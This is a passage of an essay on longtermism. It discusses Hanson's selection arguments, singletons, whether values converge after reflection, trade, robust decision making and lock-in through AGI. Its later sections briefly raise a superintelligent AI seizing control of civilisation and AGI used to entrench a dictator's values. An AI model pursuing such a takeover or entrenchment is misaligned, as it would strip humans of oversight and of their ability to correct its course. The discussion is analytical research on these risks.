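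This calculation assumes that children stay in the group. If 1% of its members left each year to join the majority, the whole advantage would disappear. So selection works reliably only on traits that people pass on reliably, and human cultures may change too quickly for that. *Staving off the Cosmic Malthus* (2009), a blogger's reply to Hanson, suggests that culture might keep evolving faster than genes and so keep overcoming genetic adaptations. The post also mentions two rebuttals: ideas are Darwinian competitors too, and computerised minds may reproduce so quickly that they evolve as fast as culture.

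The point about computerised minds seems especially strong for ems, because an em who likes making copies of itself passes that taste on to every copy. Human parents pass on their preferences less reliably. For example, the daughter of a Hutterite family may grow up to want only two children.

It is less clear what selection would favour besides reproduction. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that evolution favours growing cooperation, and suggests that this might explain why we see no sign of aliens. As a first check, the paper cites evidence that people have become less racist, less sexist and less violent, though it acknowledges in a footnote that one group of researchers could not show statistically that war deaths per person have fallen. These trends are poor evidence about the distant future. Most of them come from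 a few centuries of rising wealth, which Hanson regards as a "dreamtime" in which wealth protects people from the consequences of behaviour that selection would normally remove. More cooperation would not refute him anyway, since people can cooperate closely and still be poor.

### The colonisation frontier

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) applies the selection argument to a wave of colonists spreading between the stars a million years from now. He thinks we can predict that far ahead only by assuming that our descendants reached hard limits long before then. In this scenario, technology has almost stopped improving, and nearly everyone has the same level of it. Colonists send "seeds" to places rich in resources, such as stars. When a seed arrives, it builds a local economy until it can launch seeds of its own.

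Anyone who uses a slower method falls behind, so after hundreds of thousands of years the colonists at the front all behave alike. They grow as fast as they can, travel as fast as they reliably can, spend little on luxuries and accept a high risk of failure. Hanson expects that on average only one of a colony's seeds will survive to found another colony, whether it launches ten or ten trillion.

Hanson reaches this result without knowing anything about the people who left Earth, except that they varied enough for some to be fast. This is a very clear but narrow example of path-independent reasoning. He says it is hard to know what kinds of minds the colonists will have, or what art or languages they will favour. He allows that settled descendants far behind the front might build mansions or sculpt clouds of gas. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least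 5% of our descendants.

### Who could stop selection

Selection would no longer determine how people live if someone controlled reproduction everywhere. Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself. A democratic world government or a dictatorship could be a singleton, and either could limit births or refuse to let fast colonists leave.

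Hanson accepts this exception in *The Age of Em*, where he says that descendants could escape subsistence living if a universe-spanning government strongly regulated reproduction, or if many immovable local governments all enforced similar rules. He thinks weaker measures may not help at all. A limit on births that some people can evade selects for people good at evading it, and a rule that lets the politically powerful have more children selects for people good at gaining power.

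A reader commenting on *This is the Dream Time* suggested a mixed outcome, in which people in some regions reproduce freely and live in great poverty while other regions limit their populations. Hanson would expect the fast-growing regions to spread. However, his 2008 chapter assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If so, regions where few people live comfortably could survive indefinitely behind the front, as long as they could control births at home.

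In the same chapter, Hanson explains why the chance to form a singleton may not last. The outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a "crucial era", which begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who leaves without permission, but this becomes harder as growth slows. Once enough different kinds of colonists are far enough away and moving fast enough, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them, because everyone has the same technology and nothing can travel faster than light.

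An uncontrolled frontier and rule by a singleton may both be conditions that civilisation cannot leave once it has entered them. This kind of irreversibility makes a process path-dependent in the long run. Suppose that in each century before either has happened, there is a 2% chance that a permanent singleton forms and a separate 1% chance that uncontrolled colonisation begins. The probability that the singleton comes first is 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. If a new technology makes spaceflight easier and raises the chance of uncontrolled colonisation to 4% a century, that probability falls to 2/(2 + 4), or one-third. Life under each outcome is the same as before, but the probability that civilisation ends up with the frontier has doubled to two-thirds.

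The next great transition could easily change such odds, for example by speeding up spaceflight or by giving one group a decisive lead over the rest. Hanson recognises our era's importance in *This is the Dream Time*, where he imagines our descendants remembering that history "hung by a precarious thread on a few crucial coordination choices" that may have permanently changed their options. The selection argument is therefore a forecast of what happens if nobody takes control, and whether anybody does depends partly on the path.

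### Drifting values

More recently, in a series of recorded conversations about AI, Hanson has discussed how selection changes values. Frank Lantz paraphrases three of these conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson expects values to keep changing with or without AI, as they did when foragers became farmers, and he expects our descendants to be well adapted to their circumstances. When the AI researcher Katja Grace asked about delaying change to gain more control over future values, he thought a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He told her he is more afraid that people will coordinate globally to prevent strange changes and never leave the solar system.

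In his conversation with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, though, Hanson gave a reason to think that early choices can last. Evolution will reach the same outcome from any starting point if selection pressures are simple and strong enough to allow only one, but where several outcomes are stable, starting points leave legacies, as they have in the locations of cities and the choice of computer languages. Mowshowitz replied that this was a strong argument for working out which legacies we care about and trying to lock them in. Hanson later remarked that someone who knew only that a planet had sunlight and nutrients might have expected one best organism to take over, yet Earth has a vast variety of species.

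Legacies of this kind weaken the case for path independence. The frontier in Hanson's 2008 chapter has a nearly unique outcome because only speed keeps a colonist at the front. A settled civilisation with many ways to make a living is more like the Earth's ecosystems, so its founders could influence it for a long time. When Mowshowitz spoke of locking legacies in, Hanson replied that places that fix their customs too early tend to lose to places that keep changing. That is a good reason for caution where there are rivals, but it would not apply to a singleton, which has no rivals.

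The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Hanson's related charge that people worried about AI risk want too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of it implausible but thinks Hanson is pointing at a real discomfort. Hanson has also revised his own view. In *dreamtime drift*, he says he did not reflect much in the Dream Time essay on how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. Even if selection always prevails in the end, people who live through its return would have reason to care how it happens.

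### Whether reflection leads to the same place

A singleton would stop selection from determining the future, but it would still have to choose what to do with its power. Some writers hope that this choice would not depend much on who made it. With enough time and knowledge, people might all come to value the same things, and the differences between early factions would fade.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed a version of this idea called "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity do the thinking itself. He argues that once we are safe from extinction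 and similar disasters, we should undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible.

Neither proposal depends on everyone agreeing in the end. But reflection makes the endpoint path-independent only if people with power get the chance to reflect, their reflection leads to the same values from different starting points, and they act on the result.

Carlsmith questions whether reflection has a single result even for one person. His essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. He used to treat this as roughly his best guess about ethics, but he has come to doubt that it can provide a privileged and authoritative standard, at least without strong assumptions about how reflection turns out. One of his worries is that there are many ways to idealise a person, and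 they may give different answers.

The order in which someone meets arguments could be enough to make reflection path-dependent in the sense that matters for the far future. Suppose a woman hears a powerful case for putting her family first, adjusts her other beliefs to fit, and only then hears the case for caring about everyone equally. Her twin hears the same two arguments in the opposite order. If each argument changes how convincing the next one seems, the twins could end up with different values, even though neither has missed a fact or made a mistake in logic. They can't settle the matter by asking what their idealised selves would think, because each twin has a claim to be the idealised self.

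### The case against expecting convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would both arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it, even in reasonably good conditions and with superintelligent advisers.

People today agree on many things, including the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a campaign against disease. They would want different things once they had the technology to perfect a life by their own standard. The life with the most pleasure might be one of unvarying bliss, with hardly any preferences to satisfy.

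MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection so far to a short walk. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres must still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. How far depends on whether anything pulls them together. If each takes steps in random directions, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. If good arguments draw both towards the same view, and each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, seven steps remove about half of their initial disagreement. We can't tell from current agreement which case describes us, because people who have walked only ten metres would be close together in either.

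The spread of liberal values over the last few centuries looks like evidence of a pull, but MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations. Liberalism may be a single large trend, and a different one could easily have taken its place, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. It may suit industrial economies, which will not last for ever, or countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that many past reforms happened because the victims organised and protested, which chickens cannot do and digital minds designed never to complain could not do either.

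If liberal values could easily have lost, the far future may depend on who wins the next contest. But if industrial conditions produced those values, conditions at the endpoint would produce whatever values people have there, a view much closer to Hanson's than to Ord's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider convergence more likely if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, since people with different starting points would be trying to discover the same thing. But they doubt that people would act on what they discovered. The truth might seem alien, and people might ignore it or prefer not to find out, much as some people avoid being told how much they ought to give to charity.

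If there are no such facts, they see no reason for people to reach the same views, because ethics contains so many "free parameters". Even two people who had become classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. Each would also have chosen how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuition compared with simplicity and how far to let reflection move them from their present views.

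The argument from free parameters relies heavily on the claim, made in an earlier essay in the same series, that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the possible value. If that is right, two utilitarians who disagree slightly about pleasure would each regard the other's ideal future as a near-total loss. Someone who thinks many different futures would be almost as good as the best one can accept everything MacAskill and Moorhouse say about free parameters and still be fairly optimistic, since rough agreement would be enough.

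They also consider whether wealth and patience might direct resources toward good ends even where argument fails to persuade people. Very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually direct most of their spending. The evidence so far is discouraging. They estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Patient altruists may save more than other people and so own a growing share of all wealth. But selfish people can be patient too, and the process takes time, so it will have little effect if people make the most important decisions soon.

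MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against a popular middle position, on which humans would converge with each other after reflection but aliens and AIs would not. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that Plato might find our values ordinary after ten years in the modern world, Hanson replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that many people would expect this only because Plato was human. MacAskill and Moorhouse think shared humanity is too weak to lead people to exactly the same view. Anything strong enough to do that, such as the force of the best arguments or the nature of good experiences, would probably influence other minds too. If they are right, either it matters little which kinds of beings inherit the future, or it matters a great deal which humans do.

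### What trade could rescue

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade than in agreement. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar world, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups may also be able to share the same resources. If some people value bliss and others wisdom, they could agree to create beings who have both.

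The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* mentions another possible case, in which some people want the future to remain recognisably human and others hope for successors with very different values. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes but may disagree profoundly about what should happen afterwards.

How much a minority can gain depends on what everyone else wants. A minority might start with 1% of all resources and consider twice as many galaxies twice as good. If everyone else is content with the Milky Way, it can end up with almost all the value it hopes for. But if everyone else also wants as many galaxies as possible, for other purposes, nobody will give them up for little in return, and the minority stays at about 1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think wealth and reflection could make such unlimited wants more common. Some people may want to collect galaxies for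 their own sake. Similar groups can also be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. If two religions both want resources for worship but follow different gods, each has more to gain from a deal with environmentalists than with the other religion.

Threats could undo the benefits. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, so the future could lose most of its value even if groups carried out only a few such threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not looked deeply into this problem and are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats.

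After working through these arguments, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from below 1% in an earlier book. Both estimates are judgements rather than the output of a model. Although he strongly doubts convergence, he became more optimistic, mainly because of trade.

Even with trade, the endpoint still depends on the path. What each group gets depends on how much power it has when bargaining starts and on what would happen if the talks failed. If a handful of people hold all the power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best moral view. If a majority decides everything by vote, it may ban things that matter little to it but a great deal to a minority. The outcome also depends on when the bargaining happens. People who are still fairly poor may settle for comforts that take few resources on a cosmic scale, but once they have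 those comforts they may want more of everything, which would make it harder for the same groups to reach a deal.

### Which features the path decides

Selection and reflection are competing explanations of the endpoint. If selection operates freely, people who give up descendants for the sake of their considered values will gradually disappear, however wise those values are. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this among the things that could prevent a very good future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. Reflection can determine the endpoint only if people have enough control to hold selection back. The two are therefore not independent reasons to think that the path doesn't matter.

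Physical limits apply whatever path civilisation takes, so if it survives and keeps doing research, we can be fairly confident that it will eventually have most of the useful technology physics allows and that its growth will slow almost to nothing. If nobody controls reproduction, we can also expect, with less confidence, that people at the frontier will be thrifty and fast and that most people elsewhere will live near subsistence. We can't predict what they will believe or enjoy, except where selection allows only one outcome.

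If a singleton forms, even the prediction about living standards fails, and nearly everything that matters morally depends on who controls the singleton, how they reflect and what bargains they strike. So someone who started by reasoning about the endpoint would soon need to know about particular events along the way, such as when people will first be able to send colonists to another star and whether anyone will be able to stop them.

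## Strategies meant to help on many paths

Without knowing when colonists will leave for other stars or who could stop them, people can still choose actions that would help on most paths, such as saving money, improving institutions, adding to knowledge, making cooperation easier or spreading good values. A government that makes better decisions would be useful whether the next transition comes from brain emulations, some other kind of AI or neither. Improving government could therefore have path-independent value even if the long-run outcome depends on the path.

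### Broad and narrow approaches

The philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), distinguishes broad from targeted attempts to shape the far future. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes his definition of broad interventions as those that "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", while narrow or targeted ones aim for more specific effects. His talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013) describes the choice as one between preparing for particular pivotal challenges and making humanity better able to deal with a wide range of them.

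According to the EA Forum entry, "broad" can describe either an action that takes many steps to have its effect or one that could help in many ways. A large food reserve could help after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a huge volcanic eruption, but it takes only one step, since people eat the food. A plan to educate a future president about pandemics takes many steps and helps in one situation. Someone who doesn't know which path the future will take wants an action that could help in many ways. Extra steps only make the action less likely to work, because each one can fail.

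Beckstead, by then a programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave examples of narrow and broad work in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. His narrow example was a specific plan for how society should respond to powerful AI. His broad examples were getting governments and pundits to make precise forecasts and answer for them, speeding up economic growth, and improving scientific institutions. He thinks people should lean towards broad work if they see the future as full of unknown unknowns, and towards narrow work if they trust their detailed understanding of a particular danger. He had moved towards narrow work himself, having waited for a secret argument that AI mattered less than it seemed and never heard one. Broad work also already attracts more people, since every company that wants to expand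 is working for economic growth.

A common argument for broad efforts is that they have the better historical record. According to the EA Forum, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart made this point decades before Beckstead, using Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx as examples. But some targeted plans have worked. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes 2003), a book from the research institute RAND, describes two. The Western plan to contain Soviet Communism until it collapsed succeeded after forty years almost exactly as intended, with some luck, and American subsidies for transcontinental railways in the 1860s produced the continental economy that their designers wanted. These plans ran for decades, and nobody has seen what any effort, broad or targeted, achieves over a million years, so both records are weak evidence about the far future.

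There may also be few broad strategies whose effects last that long. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and Tarsney consider whether there are so many ways to improve the far future that they matter in nearly every choice, and reach no firm conclusion. If there are only a few, most good institutions and useful inventions will help people only for a while.

### What people can pass on

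In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) complains that people who discuss the distant future talk mostly about what they want and hardly at all about how anyone today could bring it about. He thinks influencing that future is as hard as changing a river miles downstream, but he lists several things that might last.

Innovations can accumulate if they are useful outside the society that produced them. But an inventor may change little in the long run if someone else would have made the same discovery anyway, as Bostrom's technological completion conjecture predicts for basic capabilities. Hanson similarly says that saving more to speed up growth might only bring the same future a little sooner.

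Institutions, laws and languages last because so many people coordinate around them. That also makes them hard to change, so few people get the chance. Someone might found a long-lived organisation, or take control of an old one, such as a church, and commit it to a plan. People who want the same outcome but have private reasons to pursue something else could bind themselves by contract or even through a stronger world government. Hanson is less hopeful about campaigns to spread values. If values respond to circumstances, they may revert once the campaign ends.

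Having offspring who have offspring of their own has been by far the most common strategy in the history of life. Hanson takes its dominance as evidence that it works, and suggests that the more you fill the world with things like you, the more everything else adapts to them and makes room for more. Its dominance is good evidence about how organisms spread their genes, but a person with views about the far future usually wants to pass on something other than genes. A descendant ten generations later carries on average about a thousandth of her genes and may share none of her opinions.

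Saving seems useful to people who don't know what is coming, because money can buy whatever turns out to be necessary. Hanson points out that investment returns have exceeded economic growth through most of history. A saver can then have a larger share of influence over the future than over the present, provided she can control how her heirs or trustees spend the returns. This is the main argument for patient philanthropy, in which donors invest now and give later. Later donors should also know more about which problems matter.

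Suppose a fund earns 5% a year while the world's wealth grows by 3%. The fund's share of that wealth rises by about 1.9% a year and is nearly seven times as large after a century. But if there is a 1% chance each year that a government seizes the fund or its trustees divert it, the fund has a 37% chance of lasting the century, and its expected share grows to about two and a half times its original size. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected share falls. A donor should therefore wait only if she thinks the annual risk is below about 1.9%, or if she expects to learn enough by waiting to make up for the expected loss.

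A fund also cannot grow faster than the world's wealth forever. One that started with a millionth of that wealth would own all of it after about 720 years, so returns would have to fall, or someone would have to intervene, well before then. Patient saving can move influence forward by a few centuries, but to affect the far future, the donor's successors must eventually spend the money on something that lasts.

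### Choosing between three preparations

An invented example shows when a general strategy is the better choice. A donor with one grant to make assigns probabilities to three possible paths: ems arrive first (0.2), some other AI arrives first (0.6), or neither arrives soon (0.2). The payoffs in the table measure how much good each strategy would do.

| Strategy | Ems first | Other AI first | Neither soon | Expected value | Largest regret |
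|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for ems | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Prepare for other AI | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Build general capacity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A strategy's regret on a path is how much less value it achieves there than the best available strategy would have. If ems arrive first, for example, general capacity has a value of 4 and preparing for ems has a value of 10, so the regret of general capacity is 6. A donor who maximises expected value will prepare for other AI, while one who wants to minimise her largest regret will build general capacity.

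Which option has the highest expected value depends on how likely the other-AI path is. General capacity is worth 4 on every path, so a preparation worth 10 on one path and nothing on the others beats it only if that path has more than a 40% chance. If the probabilities were 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, neither preparation would have an expected value above 3.5, so general capacity would be the best choice by expected value too.

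We can also calculate what it would be worth to know the path in advance. With the original probabilities, a donor who always learned the path before choosing would get 10 on the first two paths and 4 on the third, an average of 8.8. Without that knowledge the best she can do is 6, so the knowledge is worth 2.8. When the probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, it is worth 4.2. Greater uncertainty about the path therefore makes general capacity more attractive, but it also makes it more valuable to find out which path we are on, if anyone can.

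Real research is sometimes wrong. Suppose a study identifies the true path 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. With the original probabilities, the donor would act on its result, and her expected value would rise from 6 to 6.64. A study that is right only half the time, with its errors split equally, is more accurate than a random guess but has no value to her, because preparing for other AI is still her best choice whatever the result.

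She could also limit her regret by splitting the grant between preparing for ems and preparing for other AI. If half the money does half the good, she would get 5 on each of the first two paths and nothing on the third. Compared with general capacity, her largest regret would be lower, at 5, and her expected value would be the same, at 4. Several narrow strategies can therefore be as robust as one broad one, as long as small efforts are not wasted.

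### Robust decision making

The donor in the example can list the paths, and she knows what each strategy would achieve. Robust decision making, a method Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is for cases of "deep uncertainty", in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are, or which outcomes are best.

A computer first generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each of which combines a strategy with a guess about how the world works. If *V*(*j*, *f*) is the value of strategy *j* in future *f*, the regret of that strategy is

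max over all strategies *k* of *V*(*k*, *f*) − *V*(*j*, *f*)

The analysts look for a strategy whose regret is small in nearly all the futures, by the standards of people with different values. Then they search for futures in which it fails, redesign it and search again. The method draws on the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of minimising the largest regret, but Lempert and colleagues don't apply that rule mechanically, because it can give too much weight to a very unlikely disaster.

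Their worked case concerns what governments should do in the near term to make growth sustainable over the twenty-first century. A simple model divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. Policy can speed up "decoupling", the rate at which pollution per unit of output falls. Four measures of success represent different values. Two cover only the North and two cover the whole world, and one of each pair gives weight to the environment.

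Lempert and colleagues began with 16 fixed strategies. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, raises the rate of decoupling by one percentage point in both regions. It did well by all four measures in three futures inspired by the Global Scenarios Group, including one that describes a slide into "barbarization", and would have seemed robust if tested only on those three. But when the computer varied growth and decoupling more widely, Slight Speed-Up failed badly on the world environmental measure wherever economic growth exceeded the rate of decoupling. A crash programme did well in those futures but cost too much where the problem would largely have gone away without it. Each of the 16 strategies failed by at least one measure over a wide range of futures.

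The next candidate, No Increase, sets a pollution target for 2010 and adjusts policy every year to meet it. It looked robust until a search found a future in which speeding up decoupling in the South costs about ten times what past experience suggests, and keeping to the target ruins the Southern economy. Lempert and colleagues therefore proposed Safety Valve, which has the same target but relaxes it if the cost exceeds 1% of a region's GDP.

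Safety Valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 scenarios. In the worst of them, pollution causes epidemics that devastate the South. Lempert and colleagues brought in probabilities only at this stage, to ask how likely the 51 scenarios would have to be before governments should choose another strategy. The alternative that does best on average in those scenarios sets looser targets but enforces them whatever the cost. Governments should prefer it only if they think each of the 51 is nearly ten times as likely as each of the other scenarios. The 51 would then have a combined probability of almost 19%, although they make up about 2% of the sample. When the model allowed for a sudden technological advance, the threshold fell to five times.

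This is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, because decision-makers only have to agree on whether the chance of a disaster is above or below the level that would change their choice. But small regret doesn't guarantee a good result. In its worst future, Safety Valve scores −10 on the world environmental measure and the best available strategy still scores −2, so even perfect foresight would leave people badly off.

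Lempert and colleagues present the case to demonstrate their method, not to give policy advice. Their model has only two regions and leaves out education, for example, and a scenario generator for the next million years would leave out far more. RAND experts suggested further surprises, including a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to us. None of these seriously threatened Safety Valve, but Lempert and colleagues concede that with more time the experts could probably have found one that made it fail.

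Both redesigns made the strategy more robust by letting later governments respond to what they learned. That is a good reason to preserve the ability to change course, even for someone who distrusts the model. The essay *How to make the future better* similarly proposes that civilisation delay events that could force it onto a single trajectory, and it treats preventing autocracy as a key way to keep options open.

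### How general strategies depend on the path

General strategies can also do harm on some paths. In the interview with Beckstead, Wiblin objects that tools that make people more productive also help those who do damage, whether deliberately or not. He suspects that a large share of human activity may be unintentionally harmful.

Economic growth is a good example because its long-run value depends on which dangers lie ahead. Beckstead distinguishes risks that build up every year, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a particular step, such as the arrival of a new technology. Faster growth reduces the time we are exposed to the yearly risks, but it may leave less time to prepare for the steps. If civilisation faces a 0.1% risk of destruction every year for 200 years and then a technological step with a 10% risk, its chance of surviving both is about 74%. If faster growth halves the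 wait and the step is no more dangerous, that chance rises to about 81%. But if faster growth also raises the risk of the step above about 19%, it makes survival less likely. Beckstead guesses that growth helps overall, partly because prosperous people are more willing to compromise, but he thinks reasonable people can disagree.

Hanson's legacies also depend on the path. He expects that once robots do nearly all the work, asset values will double about as fast as the economy, so a patient fund might stop gaining on the rest of the world. A new world government could also confiscate the fund. If brain emulations (ems) come first, one person whose brain is scanned might have millions of copies, far outnumbering another person's ten grandchildren.

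Beckstead and Wiblin think better values, greater wisdom and better forecasting are safer, because they find it hard to see how these could make things worse. For values, though, this depends on people choosing the right ones to spread. Many reformers in the early twentieth century, for example, promoted eugenics as moral progress.

The donor's general capacity can fail in the same way. Suppose that if other AI arrives first, there is a 20% chance that a dictator takes over the capacity she has built and uses it to keep power, for a payoff of −10. The expected value of building general capacity then falls from 4 to about 2.3. If she lists the takeover as a separate path, preparing for other AI would still have a payoff of 10 there, so the regret of general capacity is 20. Its maximum regret, previously the lowest of any strategy, is now the highest. She would discover this only by asking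 who might control the capacity on each path.

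## Whether the effects of one transition can last

Who holds power during the next transition matters to the far future only if the effects outlast the transition. Hanson thinks lasting effects are hard to achieve. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, he asks readers to imagine standing in a river, miles upstream from the sea, and trying to make a difference that someone at its mouth would notice. You could splash, heat the water with a torch or drop in a rock, but the river would soon return to its usual flow. Even a dam may change the flow only until it fills and overflows.

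Much of society behaves the same way. If a new sandwich shop opens in a city, another may soon close because demand for sandwiches hasn't changed, leaving as many shops as before.

People can sometimes move society from one stable arrangement to another. Hanson allows that opening extra sandwich shops might start a fashion that keeps them all in business, though a later fashion could end it. He adds that society's stable arrangements are hard to map, and that the world is rarely near a point where a small effort would tip it from one to another. Such points are more likely during a great transition than at most other times, because so many arrangements change at once. It is harder to tell whether anything would keep the new arrangement in place.

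### Persistent states

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) calls the sceptical view the "washing-out hypothesis". On this view, the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks so quickly with time that their near-term effects matter most. Because the hypothesis concerns expected value, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether predictable effects can last indefinitely. They accept that actual effects can. A delayed train, for example, may change who meets whom, and so who is born for the rest of history, but nobody could have known beforehand whether the delay would make the far future better or worse.

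"The Case for Strong Longtermism" describes history as a path through the space of all possible states of the world. A persistent state is a region of that space where the world can be expected to remain for an extremely long time once it enters. Suppose there are two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither but may soon enter one. An action that raises the chance of entering the better region then has effects that won't fade quickly.

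The two-state chain of free and despotic centuries had no persistent states in this sense, because the world kept switching. Greaves and MacAskill offer human extinction and human survival as a real pair of persistent states. Their other examples are the possible goals of a superintelligent AI that comes to control civilisation, whether it seizes power or inherits it from a dictator. They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence about how far anyone can change these odds. They cautiously guess that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by at least one in 100,000.

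In an online discussion, Beckstead suggested thinking about AI under the heading of "long-term technological/cultural path dependence/lock in" instead of grouping it with global catastrophic risks. This makes sense if the main question about AI is what kind of civilisation will follow its arrival, rather than whether there will be one at all.

### What counts as a lasting effect

In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have effects that don't wash out. Such effects must be path-dependent, extremely persistent, and predictable in their influence on expected value. An invention that someone else would soon have made fails the first condition, and a short-lived fashion fails the second. A firm's lucky win in the race to build the first brain emulation might meet the first two but fail the third, because nobody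 can predict whether it would make the future better.

MacAskill prefers this description to "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody can leave. That doesn't fit some of the cases that worry him most. For example, a ruler who shapes society to his liking might be able to change it but never want to.

*What is lock-in* quotes a definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe, who count a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill thinks such a definition is hard to make strict enough to exclude trivial cases without also excluding a society that keeps changing within narrow limits. Jess Riedel's earlier definition requires a singleton run by AI with stable values, so it leaves out a permanent balance between rivals.

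MacAskill thinks the best definition of lock-in is the one in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which is based on a large fall in uncertainty about the long run. It covers human extinction and the moment when colonists have left in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again. Finnveden and colleagues judge the uncertainty from the standpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Without this condition, merely learning what was bound to happen would count as locking it in.

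They are especially concerned with "global value lock-in". After it happens, everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than seemed possible before, and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside that set. MacAskill also cares more about the survival of values than of particular people or regimes. He counts rules for how values may change as values too, so a society committed to open debate could lock in that commitment without fixing what the debates conclude.

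### More control over the future

MacAskill's mechanisms depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and colleagues define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill assumes that AGI has a reasonable chance of arriving in our lifetimes and of compressing a great deal of technological change into years or decades. Past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that reliably followed their wishes. He thinks AGI could remove each of these limits.

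MacAskill's first mechanism is an institution that AI enforces. A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last could train an AGI to understand and uphold the constitution, give it control over the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. Later versions might drift as they learned, so the government could periodically reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify the other's machines.

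Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, is much more detailed and begins with how information can be preserved. If a computer keeps several copies of a record and uses the version that most of them share, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point, three copies give a wrong majority about once in 3,400 cases, and eleven copies about once in two billion. A fire or a meteor could damage every copy in one building, so an institution would also need to keep copies far apart.

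An AI's goals are harder to keep stable while it learns. Finnveden and colleagues admit that if an AI stores its values as humans seem to, spread across many habits and intuitions, new experiences might occasionally change them. They suggest giving important decisions to freshly reset copies, having many copies with different backgrounds vote, and frequently testing the systems in use. A very cautious institution could also forbid any reasoning that might alter its values, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

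Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by giving up growth and invention. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, if it met no aliens. In both cases, they mean that stability would be feasible with AGI and enough investment. They only briefly discuss whether anyone would choose to pursue it.

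The second mechanism is immortality. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies matter because a long life alone may add little to a ruler's hold on power. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged.

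People could also pass on their values by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator would then need no secret police, since his subjects would sincerely support him. But people in a free society could also pass on their values this way. Max Planck thought science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works like this, people who gave every new generation their own moral views would end it.

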